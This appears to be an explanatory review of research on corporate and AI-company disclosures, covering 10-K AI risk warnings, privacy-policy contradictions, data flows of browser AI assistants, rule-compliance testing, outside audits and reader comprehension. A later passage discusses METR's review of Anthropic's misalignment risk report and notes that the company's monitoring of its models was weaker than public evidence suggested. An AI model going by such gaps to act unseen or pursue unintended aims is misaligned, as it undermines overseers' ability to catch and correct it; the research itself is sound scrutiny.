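About 26% of companies mentioned AI in the risk section but not in the business section. This can be consistent, because a company that uses no AI can still lose customers to a rival that does, or suffer a cyberattack that AI made easier. Companies also have a legal incentive to include warnings, which protect them, and to avoid claims about their own AI, which regulators can check. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues suggest that SEC scrutiny of exaggerated claims may explain part of the gap.

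The researchers then read 444 sentences about AI risks from 50 companies: the ten largest technology firms, 20 chosen at random, and 20 that had mentioned AI risks for the first time without mentioning AI in their business section. Most companies wrote about legal and competitive risks, often in vague or hypothetical terms. Meta, for example, warned that there was "no assurance that the usage of AI will enhance our products or services", which any company that uses AI could say. Cognizant was somewhat more concrete, writing that testing new AI applications for security, accuracy and bias was costly and could reduce its profit margins. None of the 50 companies mentioned AI's effects on jobs or the environment.

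The researchers acknowledge that they did not measure boilerplate systematically, so their conclusion that it was common rests on their reading of a small sample.

### Ratings of how specific the text is

The closest thing to a systematic measure comes from Britain. For *The AI Risk Observatory* (2026), Jaworski and Sutton had a language model rate the AI passages in 9,821 annual reports from 1,362 listed companies. In 2025, 41.2% of reports mentioned an AI risk. The model rated the risk text in these reports as follows:

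| Rating | Example from the study | Share of reports that mention AI risk |
|---|---|---|
| Boilerplate | AI "may impact our business" | About 11% |
| Moderate | AI regulation "may affect our compliance obligations" | 78.5% |
| Substantive | £5 million to bring three systems into line with the EU AI Act by a set date | 10.4% |

Jaworski and Sutton conclude that AI disclosure is rarely pure boilerplate. But their example of a moderate passage could appear unchanged in almost any company's report. If most moderate passages are equally generic, the share of boilerplate is closer to 90% than to 11%.

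But the figure for substantive text may be too low. Each report received the most common rating among its risk passages, so a report with one detailed passage and three general ones counted as moderate. The researchers also describe the ratings as approximate. The share of substantive reports has stayed near 10% since 2023, while the share of all reports that mention AI risks has roughly quadrupled.

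No one appears to have published similar ratings for the AI warnings in 10-Ks. *The AI Disclosure Paradox* (Karasan, 2026) examines a related question, what share of the AI passages in S&P 500 companies' filings from 2017 to 2025 describe technology the company was actually using. Karasan used a language model to sort 26,279 passages, then corrected the totals using 1,000 hand-checked passages, because the model had missed almost half of the passages about actual use.

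AI passages in 10-Ks rose from about 120 per 100 filings in 2017–2022 to 843 in 2023–2025. Passages about actual use rose from 31 to 126 per 100 filings, but their share of all AI passages fell from 26.2% to 14.9%. Across all the filings in the study, most of the growth was in a category for general or uncertain statements, and companies' plans and pilot projects did not account for the falling share. Karasan points out that the general category can include informative text, such as a specific risk, so the decline does not directly measure boilerplate.

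### Comparing a filing with last year's

Accounting researchers compare the text of a company's filing with its previous filing to see what is new, and with filings from other companies in its industry to see what is particular to the company. This method doesn't require anyone to judge how specific each passage is.

Both comparisons are necessary. A sentence about a company's only factory may stay the same for ten years and still be specific to that company, while a new paragraph about generative AI may match what every competitor added at the same time. *Assessing Post-Reform Changes in Risk Disclosure Quality* (2026), a study of Japanese filings, therefore measures boilerplate separately from similarity to the previous year's text. The distinction matters for AI because so many companies added their first warning in 2023 or 2024, and a year-on-year comparison alone would treat all of those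 warnings as new information.

In a 2011 study, Brown and Tucker applied the year-on-year comparison to the section of the 10-K in which managers discuss the company's results. Companies whose business had changed more, for example in profitability, also changed the text more. Share prices reacted more when the text had changed more. But over the years the sections grew longer and more like the previous year's, and the price reactions weakened. Brown and Tucker took this as a sign that the section had become less useful.

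Cohen and colleagues disagreed. They thought the filings still contained information that investors were missing. To test this, they used four measures of similarity to compare American companies' 10-Ks and quarterly reports from 1995 to 2014 with those the same companies had filed a year earlier. Each month they sorted companies into five groups by how much the text had changed. They then calculated the return from buying shares in the group with the fewest changes and betting against the group with the most, holding each position for three months.

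After adjustment for common risk factors, this strategy earned between 0.34% and 0.58% a month, or up to about 7% a year, when the portfolio gave larger companies more weight. Using only changes to the filings' risk factors section, it earned 1.88% a month on one measure, but the researchers call their results for individual sections suggestive because the numbers varied between measures. Large changes also predicted lower profits and more bankruptcies. The researchers classified 86% of the changes as negative in tone, which fits the legal pressure to disclose bad news.

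One example is the medical company Baxter. In its 10-K for 2008, Baxter warned that it might face "additional charges" over its Colleague infusion pump. A year later it changed this to "substantial additional charges, including significant asset impairments". The share price did not react when Baxter filed the new version in February 2010. That spring, after news of tighter regulation and a recall of the pump, the shares fell by more than 20% in about two weeks.

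Both versions of the warning were hypothetical, and a count of hedging words would barely distinguish them. The information was in the edit, so a careful reader can learn something new even from a document that is mostly repeated text. However, the result is an average over thousands of companies, and many individual edits mean little. The effect may also have weakened since 2014, because investors can now easily automate comparing versions.

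### Whether companies edit their AI warnings after incidents

If the same were true of AI warnings, a company should revise them when its AI causes harm. Allmendinger and colleagues tested this by matching public records of AI incidents with SEC filings. They found 1,901 incidents in which a company involved had filed reports both before and after. They used language models to sort the incidents and the warnings into 24 types of risk, and the labels closely matched a human coder's on samples of each.

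For half of the incidents, no company involved had disclosed that type of risk before the incident or did so in its next filing. For 845 incidents, a company had disclosed it both times. The researchers checked what had happened to the warning:

| Next filing | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Same text | 378 | 45% |
| Edits that add nothing about the type of risk | 368 | 44% |
| More about the type of risk, but not the incident | 66 | 8% |
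| Names the technology, product or harm involved | 23 | 2.7% |
| Company reports the incident itself, here or in a separate filing | 10 | 1.2% |

Specific edits to AI risk statements are rare. Tesla made one in July 2022, after a fatal crash, when it mentioned its Full Self-Driving feature by name. More typically, Meta added AI agents to its warnings without acknowledging that the risk had already materialised.

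These results suggest that readers can rarely learn about an AI failure from changes to a company's AI risk warning. They don't show that companies broke the law. Five very large companies accounted for 76% of the incidents, and a misleading image in Google's search results is too small to matter to most Alphabet shareholders. *Lazy Prices* measured changes across whole filings, which can reflect lawsuits, recalls and departing executives, so its result doesn't show that edits to AI passages are informative.

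The more risks a company lists, the more often it will be right by chance. To allow for this, Allmendinger and colleagues shuffled the types of risk among each company's incidents within a year. Companies had warned of 62% of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, compared with 54% in the shuffled data, so the warnings matched their actual problems only slightly better than chance. But they had warned of only 1% of harms to society, such as disinformation, compared with 29% in the shuffled data. Such harms seldom cost the company money, and securities law requires companies to disclose only risks that matter to investors.

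Some evidence suggests that investors use the warnings. Allmendinger and colleagues cite a study by Jiang and colleagues in which share prices moved less after an AI incident if the company had already disclosed the risk. Investors may have taken the warning into account, or the companies that issue warnings may have shares that are less sensitive to AI problems.

### Whether the method would work for other AI disclosures

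Applying *Lazy Prices* to model cards or privacy policies is harder, because three conditions that make edits to a 10-K informative are mostly missing.

- **Liability:** Leaving bad news out of a 10-K is risky, so unchanged text is some evidence that nothing has gone wrong. A developer rarely faces a lawsuit for leaving a fault out of a model card, so an unchanged card may only mean that nobody has looked at it.
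- **Schedule:** Every listed company has to reconsider its 10-K once a year. Companies revise privacy policies when they choose, and a new system card usually describes a different model, so its text would change even if the risks had not.
- **Paid readers:** Investors can profit from noticing an edit, yet most seem to have missed them. The delayed price movements were about a fifth smaller where more readers than usual had downloaded both years' filings. Users of a chatbot have even less reason to compare two versions of its policy.

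No one seems to have tested whether edits to AI disclosures predict later problems. Edits to AI companies' privacy policies often reflect new products or regulators' demands, but those are things that have already happened. The incident databases would make it possible to test for prediction, even for private companies. OpenAI, which Allmendinger and colleagues excluded because it was private, was linked to more incidents than any company in their sample except Alphabet. A researcher could score each edit before looking at the incidents, then check whether companies that added specific warnings later had more incidents of that kind than companies that did not.

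### Enforcement against false AI claims

The SEC has mostly pursued companies for exaggerating their use of AI, a practice it calls "AI washing". In March 2024, two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, agreed to pay a combined $400,000 over false claims about the AI they used. In January 2025, the SEC charged Presto Automation, a listed company that sold a voice system for taking drive-through orders. Presto had claimed the system removed the need for human order-takers, but people helped with most orders.

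Some later cases are simple fraud and have little bearing on how listed companies word their filings. In one that Romero (2026) describes in *Fake signals, frozen accounts*, the SEC alleges that a fake AI trading platform took $12.5 million from more than 300 investors. The SEC's review of what AI companies tell investors is more relevant. The agency's enforcement chief, David Woodcock, described the review in October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *SEC Enforcement Chief Says AI Disclosures Could Trigger Action*.

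Nobody appears to have isolated the effect of these cases on companies' wording. Karasan's figures give little sign that AI text became more specific. Passages about actual use rose from about 9 per 100 filings in 2023 to 39 in 2025, but their share of all AI passages stayed between 12% and 14%. Companies also adopted more AI in those years, which could explain the rise even if the SEC's cases had no effect. Cases about false boasts give other companies no reason to make vague warnings more precise, though they do give them a reason to delete their own boasts.

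In 2024, SEC staff also asked for more precise warnings, telling companies to define what they mean by AI, describe risks particular to their business and have evidence for their claims. The Commission has declined to turn these requests into AI-specific rules.

The history of cybersecurity disclosures is a reason to be cautious about such requests. Before the SEC issued guidance in 2011, companies that disclosed cybersecurity risks were more likely to suffer a breach later, so the warnings helped investors identify vulnerable companies. According to research cited by Allmendinger and colleagues, this link weakened after the guidance because companies began to disclose the risk whether or not they were especially exposed to it. The same may be happening with AI warnings, which 72% of S&P 500 companies included by 2025, up from 12% two years earlier.

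## Whether disclosures match what AI systems do

To check whether a disclosure is accurate, a researcher has to compare it with something other than another company's wording: a different statement by the same company, the data its product sends, the model's answers, or the company's internal records. Anyone can compare two passages in a public policy. Claims that depend on internal records are the hardest to check, because the company decides who can see those records.

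### Contradictions inside a policy

If a company denies collecting personal information in one paragraph of its privacy policy and mentions collecting email addresses in another, a reader can tell that something is wrong without seeing the product. *PolicyLint* (Andow, Mahmud and colleagues, 2019) describes software that finds such conflicts. The software reduces each sentence to who collects or shares which data with whom, and whether the sentence affirms or denies it. It also needs a record of which kinds of data belong to which categories, such as email addresses to personal information. It builds this record from the policies themselves, which often contain phrases such as "demographic information, such as your age and gender".

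The software reports a logical contradiction when a company's policy denies collecting a broad category of data but admits collecting something within it, or when it both denies and admits collecting the same thing. A company can say without contradiction that it collects "personal information" but not names, because it may collect other kinds of personal information.

The researchers ran the software on the policies of 11,430 popular free Android apps, collected in 2017, and 14.2% contained at least one logical contradiction. They read 510 of the 9,906 reported contradictions in context and found that 97.3% were real. That figure may not hold for the rest, because the researchers selected reports about particular types of data and began with the most popular apps. PurPliance, a 2021 tool by Bui and colleagues, found contradictions in 18.1% of the policies in a collection of about 23,100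 Android apps. In tests, 95% of its reports were right, but it found only half of the real contradictions, so the true share is probably higher.

A contradiction shows that at least one statement is false or badly worded, but not which one. Andow and colleagues emailed the developers behind the 260 policies they had checked, and 11 replied. Two said that the conflicting passage was left over from an earlier version and that they did not collect email addresses. If so, the statement denying collection was the accurate one. Another developer said that an email address is personal information only if it contains the user's name. Templates also caused some of the contradictions, since 59 of the contradictory policies came from three templates.

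*Privacy Washing* (Brackin, 2026) looks for a looser kind of conflict. "We do not sell your personal information" and "we share identifiers with advertising partners" can both be literally true because "sell" has a legal definition, but someone who read only the first would not expect the second. Notion, for example, promised not to disclose user information to advertise third-party products on its service, yet disclosed online identifiers through advertising services in a way that might count as a sale under California law.

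Brackin used three language models to split policies into single statements and label each one a commitment or a practice. Filters then reduced 95,585 possible pairs to 293, and the models voted on whether each pair conflicted. Brackin found conflicts at 15 of 123 companies (12.2%) in policies from early 2026, and at 42 of 115 companies (36.5%) in an older set from 2015. The gap exaggerates any improvement, because the older policies went through fewer filters. When Brackin repeated the study with the same filters for both sets, the figures were 13.0% for 2026 and 25.2% for 2015, though the two sets still contained different kinds of companies.

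The main run found no conflicts in the policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Perplexity, which were among the 123 companies. This is only weak evidence in their favour, because the filters removed every pair from 63 of the companies before the models voted. A company can also avoid conflicts by promising very little. The software extracted only three commitments from Airbnb's policy, and the models found no conflicts there.

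Nobody knows how often the models' verdicts are right, because no panel of legal experts has checked them. In an early pilot, a human reviewer considered 45 of 71 flagged pairs genuine, but the models dismissed 57 of the 71, so they rejected at least 31 pairs that the reviewer accepted. The repeat study used different models and produced a similar overall rate, but only eight of the 12 companies with reproducible conflicts in the first run appeared again. The method seems better suited to estimating how common such conflicts are than to accusing a particular company. Brackin also has a commercial interest in software that analyses privacy policies.

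Consistency is no guarantee of accuracy either, since a company can make the same false statement throughout its policy.

### Data that apps request and send

The next kind of check compares a policy with the product. *An In-Depth Investigation of Data Collection in LLM App Ecosystems* (Wu, Jaff and colleagues, 2024) examines apps that run inside ChatGPT, which OpenAI calls GPTs. Some GPTs contain "Actions", which send data to outside services. The developer of an Action has to describe in ordinary language each piece of data it takes, so that the model sends the right data. The researchers could therefore find out what an Action requests without running it.

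They collected 4,592 Actions in May 2024. A language model sorted the requested data into 145 types, such as email addresses and search queries, then compared each item with the relevant sentences in the Action's privacy policy. It chose among five labels:

| Label | What the policy disclosed | What the Action requested |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | A timestamp for each request | The end time of a query |
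| Vague | Data about how people use the service, and what they post | A script |
| Omitted | Only a user name and mailing address | An email address |
| Ambiguous | No active collection of personal data, but use of it to improve the service | Shopping category |
| Incorrect | No collection of customers' personal information | The user's level of fitness |

For most types of data, the policies usually disclosed nothing. Only 5.8% of Actions had a policy that covered all the data they requested. The paper's abstract describes these policies' disclosures as clear, but the 5.8% appears to include vague ones.

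The 5.8% figure is probably too low. Reviewers checked the language model's answers on 625 items from 113 policies and found that 87.4% were right. The model caught 98.8% of the real gaps in disclosure, but 13.4% of the gaps it reported were not real. These figures imply that about three quarters of the items had a real gap and that the model wrongly reported one for nearly half of the rest. If the model's errors were independent, an Action that requested five types of data and disclosed them all would have only about a 4% chance of passing. The errors probably weren't independent, which would raise the chance somewhat.

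The types of error fit this explanation. A third of the errors involved users' queries, which the model sometimes marked as undisclosed even when the policy covered "all user input". Another quarter came from paraphrases, such as "sex" for "gender". Still, if three quarters of the items had real gaps, most Actions left something out.

Many developers had apparently not written a policy for their Action. Nearly 39% of the policies appeared more than once. Among those that appeared at least four times, a third belonged to another service, such as GitHub or Google, and 27% were empty. Some Actions linked to OpenAI's policy, and a few to a tracking pixel. Wu and colleagues also found policies from one free generator that were nearly identical except for the Action's name. A link to GitHub's policy satisfies a rule that every Action must have a policy, but GitHub's policy doesn't describe another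 developer's Action.

A written specification shows what an app asks for, but researchers have to record the app's traffic to find out what it sends. They usually place a program called a proxy between the browser and the internet. Because websites encrypt their traffic, the researchers install a certificate that makes the browser trust the proxy, which can then decrypt each message, record it and pass it on. The record shows where the data went and what they contained. If the receiving address belongs to the product's developer, the researchers classify the transfer as first-party, and otherwise as third-party.

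*Big Help or Big Brother?* (Vekaria, Canino and colleagues, 2025) used this method on ten popular AI assistants that people add to the Chrome browser. On each of 20 websites, the researchers asked every assistant to summarise a page and then answer a question about it. Half of the sites were public, such as CNN and Wikipedia. The other half, such as a university health portal and an email account, required a login and showed private information.

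The clearest mismatch involved Harpa, whose Chrome store page claimed "we do not collect or sell userdata". Its traffic showed that it collected health records, students' academic data and personal messages. Harpa's data disclosures did list website content among the data it collected. A careful reader could have noticed the conflict, but the traffic was needed to show which statement was false.

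Vekaria and colleagues did not calculate an overall mismatch rate because they were mainly studying tracking, but their tables allow a rough comparison. Only three of the ten assistants (Sider, Harpa and Wiseone) disclosed that they collected website content, while at least four others (Merlin, MaxAI, Monica and ChatGPT for Google) also extracted it. Merlin's disclosures mentioned only personally identifiable information and location, yet it also captured what users typed into forms, including a Social Security number on a tax website, and sent users' queries to Google Analytics. These short disclosures use fixed categories, so a longer privacy policy may have covered some of this.

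Perplexity disclosed no data collection, although its assistant sent the user's queries and the page's address to the company's server. Whether that counts as a mismatch depends on what "collection" means. The traffic also showed that when a user asked for a summary, Perplexity's server fetched the page itself, a safeguard that kept it from reading pages that required the user's login.

Older studies of ordinary apps found high mismatch rates, but they counted different things. Bui and colleagues reported mismatches between policies and data flows in 69.7% of Android apps. Their tool also checked the purpose of each transfer, so using data for an undisclosed reason counted as a mismatch. Brackin cites another study that found a rate of up to 42.4%. A rate that includes omissions will usually be much higher than one that includes only false denials, so the two are not interchangeable.

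Even stock sentences can be false. *On The Ridiculousness of Notice and Consent* (2019) found 9,424 apps that sent personal identifiers without TLS, the standard encryption for internet traffic. About 2,700 of them (28.4%) claimed to take measures to secure data transfers.

Network traffic can't show what a company does with data after receiving it. The company may keep the data for a day or for years, train a model on it, or pass it to a partner from its own servers.

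### Tests of a model's behaviour

Several developers publish rules for how their models should behave, and anyone with access to a model can test whether it follows them. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) automates this testing. The software extracts rules from a developer's published guidelines, writes prompts to test each one, and has language models judge the answers. The researchers tested 16 models from six developers on more than 100 rules and found compliance gaps of up to 20%. Developers have since replaced many of these models, so the scores are a poor guide to current ones.

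The study's main test used the developer's own models as judges, which makes it harder for the developer to blame a low score on an outsider's misreading of its rules. If OpenAI's judge finds that OpenAI's model broke a rule, then the rule, the model or the judge needs attention. A good score is less conclusive, because a model and a judge from the same company may misunderstand a rule in the same way.

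Many rules are too ambiguous to grade as a simple pass or fail. Suppose a developer's rules require a model to be candid and also to avoid discouraging people. A user shares a weak business plan, and the model praises its one good idea before mentioning that the costs don't add up. One judge might consider this tactful and another evasive, and both could quote the rules. A low score on such a rule may be due more to unclear wording than to the model's behaviour.

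Vague rules also make a developer look more compliant. A single answer can show that a model broke a rule never to reveal a user's password, but almost any answer can be read as following a rule to "act responsibly". A developer that replaced vague rules with precise ones could lower its compliance score without changing its model. Comparisons between developers are therefore fair only when their rules are about equally specific.

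Judges' errors matter most for models that usually comply. If a model breaks a rule in 5% of its answers and the judge is wrong 10% of the time in either direction, the measured violation rate will be

0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.10 = 0.14

or 14%, nearly three times the true rate. Checking a sample of verdicts by hand lets researchers correct the score.

Even if a model breaks a rule in none of 300 independent tests, its true violation rate could be as high as 1% at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, a service handling a million similar requests a day would break the rule about 10,000 times daily. The estimate assumes that the test prompts resemble what users ask, which outsiders can't easily confirm without access to real conversations.

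An assistant's answers can also be evidence of how it handles user data. Vekaria and colleagues invented a wealthy millennial man from southern California who liked horse riding, and revealed these facts one at a time to each browser assistant. They then asked yes/no questions about him, both in the same tab and in a new one. After the researchers had revealed the facts through searches, four assistants answered all five questions correctly and recommended a riding activity for his holiday, even in a new tab. Perplexity's assistant told the researchers that it did not build user profiles, and its test answers were consistent with that.

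The researchers also asked assistants that had not received the facts the same questions. Sider and Monica still answered yes about the man's age and interests. Without this control, a lucky guess would have looked like evidence of a stored profile. The opposite mistake is also possible, because an assistant can deny having information the company has on file.

### What outside assessors can see

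Some safety claims cannot be checked from traffic and model outputs alone. For example, a developer might state that it monitors its models' actions and would catch dangerous behaviour. To check this, an assessor has to know what the monitors cover, what they have missed and how staff respond to alerts.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue that public information is rarely detailed enough to check whether a company's disclosures match what its systems do. It often leaves out the exact conditions of a test, and readers can't tell whether the company softened or withheld bad results. They propose four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which they considered the best of existing practice in January 2026, assessors still rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, assessors could rule out significant deception by the company, but nobody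 yet knew how to carry out such an audit. Several of the paper's authors have a stake in the proposal because they work for organisations that assess AI companies, though the problem they describe is real.

An October 2026 review by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, shows how much a public reader can miss. *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* examines part of a risk report that Anthropic had published. Anthropic's report concluded that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, which means a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend.

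METR's best guess was that Anthropic's conclusion was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. But it called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led METR to believe that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

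A conclusion can therefore be correct even when the evidence for it is poor. The reason for the low risk affects how long the conclusion will last. If a model is safe mostly because it can't do much harm, a more capable successor may not be safe, whereas monitoring that works well might also protect against the successor. Someone who read only Anthropic's public report could follow its argument and conclusion but could not see the examples that weakened the case for its monitoring. After METR's review, the public knows that the withheld examples were unfavourable but still can't judge for itself how serious they were.

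Reviews like this one may become more common. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to that of its employees. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside organisations, each with an agreed scope. The organisations publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

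Some secrecy is reasonable, since details of a safeguard could help someone get around it. Brundage and colleagues suggest publishing a summary or redacted report while giving the full one to the company's board and, in some cases, regulators. But readers can't tell whether a redaction hides a harmless technical detail or the strongest evidence against a company's claim. Assessors can help by stating whether the missing material strengthens or weakens the public case, as METR did. A delay can matter as much as a redaction, because Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's findings may become misleading within days or weeks as the system changes.

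### Why training-data claims resist checking

Outsiders can sometimes show that a developer used a particular text. If a model reproduces several pages of an obscure novel word for word, it almost certainly saw the novel, or long extracts from it, during training. A failure to reproduce the novel is much harder to interpret. Shen and colleagues explain that a model can memorise a text without repeating it in its answers, and that even deliberate attempts to extract training data recover only some of it.

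Suppose researchers can extract 1% of the documents a model was trained on. If the developer used a certain archive, researchers who test 300 documents from it have about a 95% chance of extracting at least one. A novelist whose only book was used would have a 1% chance of extracting it. But nobody outside the company knows the extraction rate, and the developer may have trained the model to avoid repeating text. Repeated failures could therefore mean either that the developer never used the archive or that the model rarely reproduces its training text.

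Extracting a text from a model doesn't always show where the model learned it. A famous speech appears on thousands of websites, so a model that can recite it might have learned it from any of them. This makes it difficult to test a claim that a developer used only licensed copies.

Shen and colleagues distinguish two questions about a list of training data: whether the developer used everything on the list, and whether the list includes everything the developer used. Researchers who have the listed texts can investigate the first by checking whether the model predicts those texts better than similar ones it wasn't trained on, since training on a text usually improves a model's predictions of it.

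The second question is much harder, because researchers have to know what to look for. They can test for an undisclosed newspaper archive only if someone suspects that the developer used it. Even with a copy of the dataset, they might confirm that every file in it was used to train the model and still not know whether the developer had given them every file. The completed EU forms and California statements have the same weakness, however detailed they are.

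A promise not to train on users' conversations is equally hard to confirm. A user could type an invented sentence into a chatbot and later ask a new model to complete it. An exact completion would suggest that the company had broken its promise. But a model is unlikely to memorise a sentence it saw only once, so a failure to complete it would be almost no evidence that the company had kept its promise.

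Prompting a model cannot reveal whether some claims are true, such as whether people consented to the use of their data or what a company paid the workers who labelled it. Shen and colleagues suggest that checks on such claims may have to begin with complaints from consumers, data workers or vendors who know that a disclosure is wrong. Litigation can also expose what a disclosure left out, as it did with Anthropic's pirated books.

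## Whether disclosures change what readers understand

Even an accurate disclosure may leave readers no better informed. Researchers measure whether people open a document, understand it, trust the company, and act differently afterwards. Studies often treat one of these outcomes as a stand-in for another, although one can easily change without the other. A user who learns from a chatbot's privacy policy that staff may read conversations may reasonably trust the company less. Another user may glance at an attractive privacy page and trust the company more without learning anything. If a study measured only trust, the page would score higher than the policy.

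### How many people open the text

Browsing records are better evidence of reading than surveys, because people may overstate how much they read. *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen, 2009) tracked 45,091 American households that visited the websites of 66 software companies in January 2007. The households had agreed to install a program that recorded every page they visited and how long they stayed. All 66 companies posted their licences online but let people buy without opening them.

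Visitors opened a licence in 55 of 120,545 visits to companies that sold software, or about one visit in 2,200. Many visitors were probably not shopping, but even among those who started to check out, only 6 of 3,534 (0.17%) opened a licence that month. The median time on a licence was 29 seconds, though an average one takes eight to ten minutes to read. The published version of the study (2014), covering 48,154 monthly visitors and 90 companies, again found one or two readers per thousand shoppers.

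Those few readers opened the licences of small companies and free software providers more often, perhaps because they expected more unpleasant surprises there. People seem to read licences when they see a reason to, which happens rarely.

An optional link is easy to ignore, so Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2018), in *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, made the policies part of the sign-up process. They asked 543 people to join an invented social network called NameDrop. A "quick join" button let people skip the privacy policy, and 74% used it. The rest spent an average of 73 seconds on a text that takes about half an hour to read. Everyone then saw the terms of service, which take at least 15 minutes to read, and spent an average of 51 seconds on them.

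NameDrop's terms allowed it to share users' data with their employers and the US National Security Agency, and required users to hand over their first-born child as payment. The researchers report that 98% of participants missed these clauses, and 93% accepted the terms. Acceptance alone is weak evidence that someone didn't read the terms, because a person who noticed the clause about the child could have taken it for a joke. The reading times are more convincing, because people who refused the terms spent 90 seconds longer on them than people who accepted.

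Chatbot users say they read much more than this. In *Hoovered up as a data point*, Malki, Polamarasetty and colleagues (2025) surveyed 211 people in the UK who used chatbots at least monthly, and 23.7% said they had read a chatbot's privacy policy or terms of use. The researchers suggest that some respondents may have counted help pages and short notices. Chatbot users may also be more curious about privacy than people buying software in 2007, but a survey can't establish that.

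Companies can get more people to open a disclosure with a small change to the link. The Behavioural Insights Team's *Improving consumer comprehension of online contractual terms and privacy policies* (2019) describes six randomised experiments for the British government. In one of them, 1,832 people saw a page inviting them to open an account with an imaginary retailer. About 16% opened the retailer's privacy policy, compared with about 33% when the link said that the policy took less than five minutes to read.

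The same experiment shows that opening a policy is a poor measure of understanding it. Another message addressed people by name and told them they were in control of their data. It raised the opening rate by only about four percentage points, but the group that saw it answered 22% more questions about the policy correctly than the control group. The group that saw the reading time answered 14% more correctly than the control group. Scores differed between groups even among people who never opened the policy. The Behavioural Insights Team could not explain this and suggests chance may have played a part.

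It also raised the possibility that announcing a 15-minute read would put people off. The average AI privacy policy in Tao and colleagues' collection would take about 13 minutes to read at 250 words a minute, so an AI company might not get the same benefit from an honest label.

### Clearer notices

The best-known test of simpler wording found almost no benefit. Ben-Shahar and Chilton (2016), in *Simplification of Privacy Disclosures*, had a market research firm run an online survey about risky sexual behaviour, presented as supporting the development of treatments for sexually transmitted diseases. Each respondent saw one of six versions of a privacy notice or, in the control group, a blank screen. The notices all described the same policy but followed all, some or none of the recommendations for clear drafting, such as informative headings, concrete examples and a readable font.

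Clearer versions of the privacy policy did little or nothing to change respondents' understanding, their expectations about their rights, or their willingness to share personal information. The policy was deliberately alarming and stated that the researchers would sell the data, give it to insurance companies and not keep it locked up. The University of Chicago Law School's *Bringing Data to the Privacy Debate* quotes Chilton as saying that people were "very pleased" with the policy, and reports him saying that those who saw a blank screen were satisfied too.

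Ben-Shahar had already argued in print that disclosure fails, so the two researchers circulated a draft of their paper before collecting any data. This makes it less likely that they chose their methods or analysis to suit the result.

The setting limits how far the result applies to other disclosures. Respondents had already started the survey and had no rival survey to switch to, so someone who understood the notice could do little except withhold answers or leave. A chatbot user can change a setting, switch to another service or avoid certain subjects for years. The survey's supposed medical purpose may also have persuaded people to answer regardless of what the notice said. Because every notice described the same policy, the experiment did not test whether clear notices help people tell a careful company from a careless one.

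Ben-Shahar (2017) later told a congressional committee that simplified privacy disclosures would not change the behaviour of consumers or of the companies collecting their data. The experiment supports the claim about consumers, at least in one setting, but did not test how companies respond.

Lior Strahilevitz and Matthew Kugler tested the content of policies instead of their design. They had 1,441 American users of email and social media read policy excerpts about Facebook's facial recognition and Google's automated analysis of emails. Some read older passages criticised as too vague, and others read newer, explicit ones. The University of Chicago Law School reports that the wording made no measurable difference, although people appeared to have read it closely. Many thought they had agreed to practices they considered highly intrusive, even when they had read only the vague passages.

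Lawyers and judges distinguish between vague and precise passages. Replacing "may share information" with a precise description could therefore matter in court without changing what ordinary users believe they have accepted.

Text that people never read can also affect them later. *Consumer Psychology and the Problem of Fine Print Fraud* (Furth-Matzkin and Sommers, 2019) reports four studies in which unread clauses had a harmful psychological effect on consumers who later discovered that a company had deceived them. If people assume that the small print binds them, they may be less inclined to complain, so a disclosure can protect a company without informing anyone.

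### Redesigned notices that worked

Two of the Behavioural Insights Team's other experiments did improve understanding. In one, 1,812 people saw the checkout page of an online shop selling a T-shirt. In the other, 1,867 people used a price comparison website to look for pet insurance. Both groups then answered eight multiple-choice questions:

| Text | New design | Correct answers compared with control | Trust in the company |
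|---|---|---|---|
| Shop's terms | Full text in a scrolling box | +26.3% | No significant change |
| Shop's terms | Four key terms with icons | +33.9% | No significant change |
| Shop's terms | Four key terms as questions and answers | +36.0% | No significant change |
| Insurance site's privacy policy | Pop-up explanations as people typed | +8.9% | No significant change |
| Insurance site's privacy policy | Key points with icons | +6.8% | Fell |
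| Insurance site's privacy policy | Key points under headings that expand | −4.2% (not significant) | No significant change |

In the shop experiment, the control group had to click a link to see any of the terms. Displaying the full, unsimplified text produced nearly three quarters of the gain from the best summary. On the insurance site, the control group already saw the key points on the page, and redesigning them produced much smaller gains. The experiments suggest that showing people information helps more than refining its style. This may be one reason Ben-Shahar and Chilton found so little effect, since everyone outside their control group saw a notice.

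The expanding headings probably failed for the same reason. People had to click seven times to see seven points that the control group could read without clicking. Many companies present their privacy policies in this layered format, so the format is worth testing on real AI policies.

The Behavioural Insights Team's participants also had an unusual reason to pay attention, because they knew that questions would follow and earned about ten pence for each correct answer. The gains are therefore better evidence of how a redesign can help motivated readers than of how it would help customers in a hurry. Even with payment, people who saw the shop's best summary answered an average of only 4.6 of the eight questions correctly, up from 3.4.

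In the shop experiment, people who saw a summary did much better on the terms it contained and no worse on the others, so the summary didn't draw attention away from what it left out. But the researchers chose the four terms in the summary, and a company that wrote its own might choose the reassuring ones.

### Why trust is a poor test

The icons on the insurance site improved understanding but reduced trust. The Behavioural Insights Team suggests that trust may have fallen because people saw more clearly that the company could make money from their data. If so, the notice worked, even though a company that judged it by customer satisfaction would have dropped it.

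Notices can also reduce trust for reasons that have little to do with their content. The American Marketing Association's *The Bulletproof Glass Effect* (2023) describes a field experiment that varied how visible a privacy notice was. Prominent, detailed notices could drive customers away, even when they stressed protection or left out worrying practices. The name refers to the way bulletproof glass in a house makes a visitor worry about the neighbourhood. Such notices did help when customers already had reason to be distrustful.

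Companies therefore have a commercial reason to make even a favourable disclosure hard to notice. A useful study would measure whether trust rises when a notice describes careful practices and falls when it describes careless ones. It would have to show people notices from companies whose practices really differ.

### Readers of model cards

The eight people in Hugging Face's user studies most wanted a model card to include the model's intended task. They also mentioned training data, instructions for use, known limitations and the licence.

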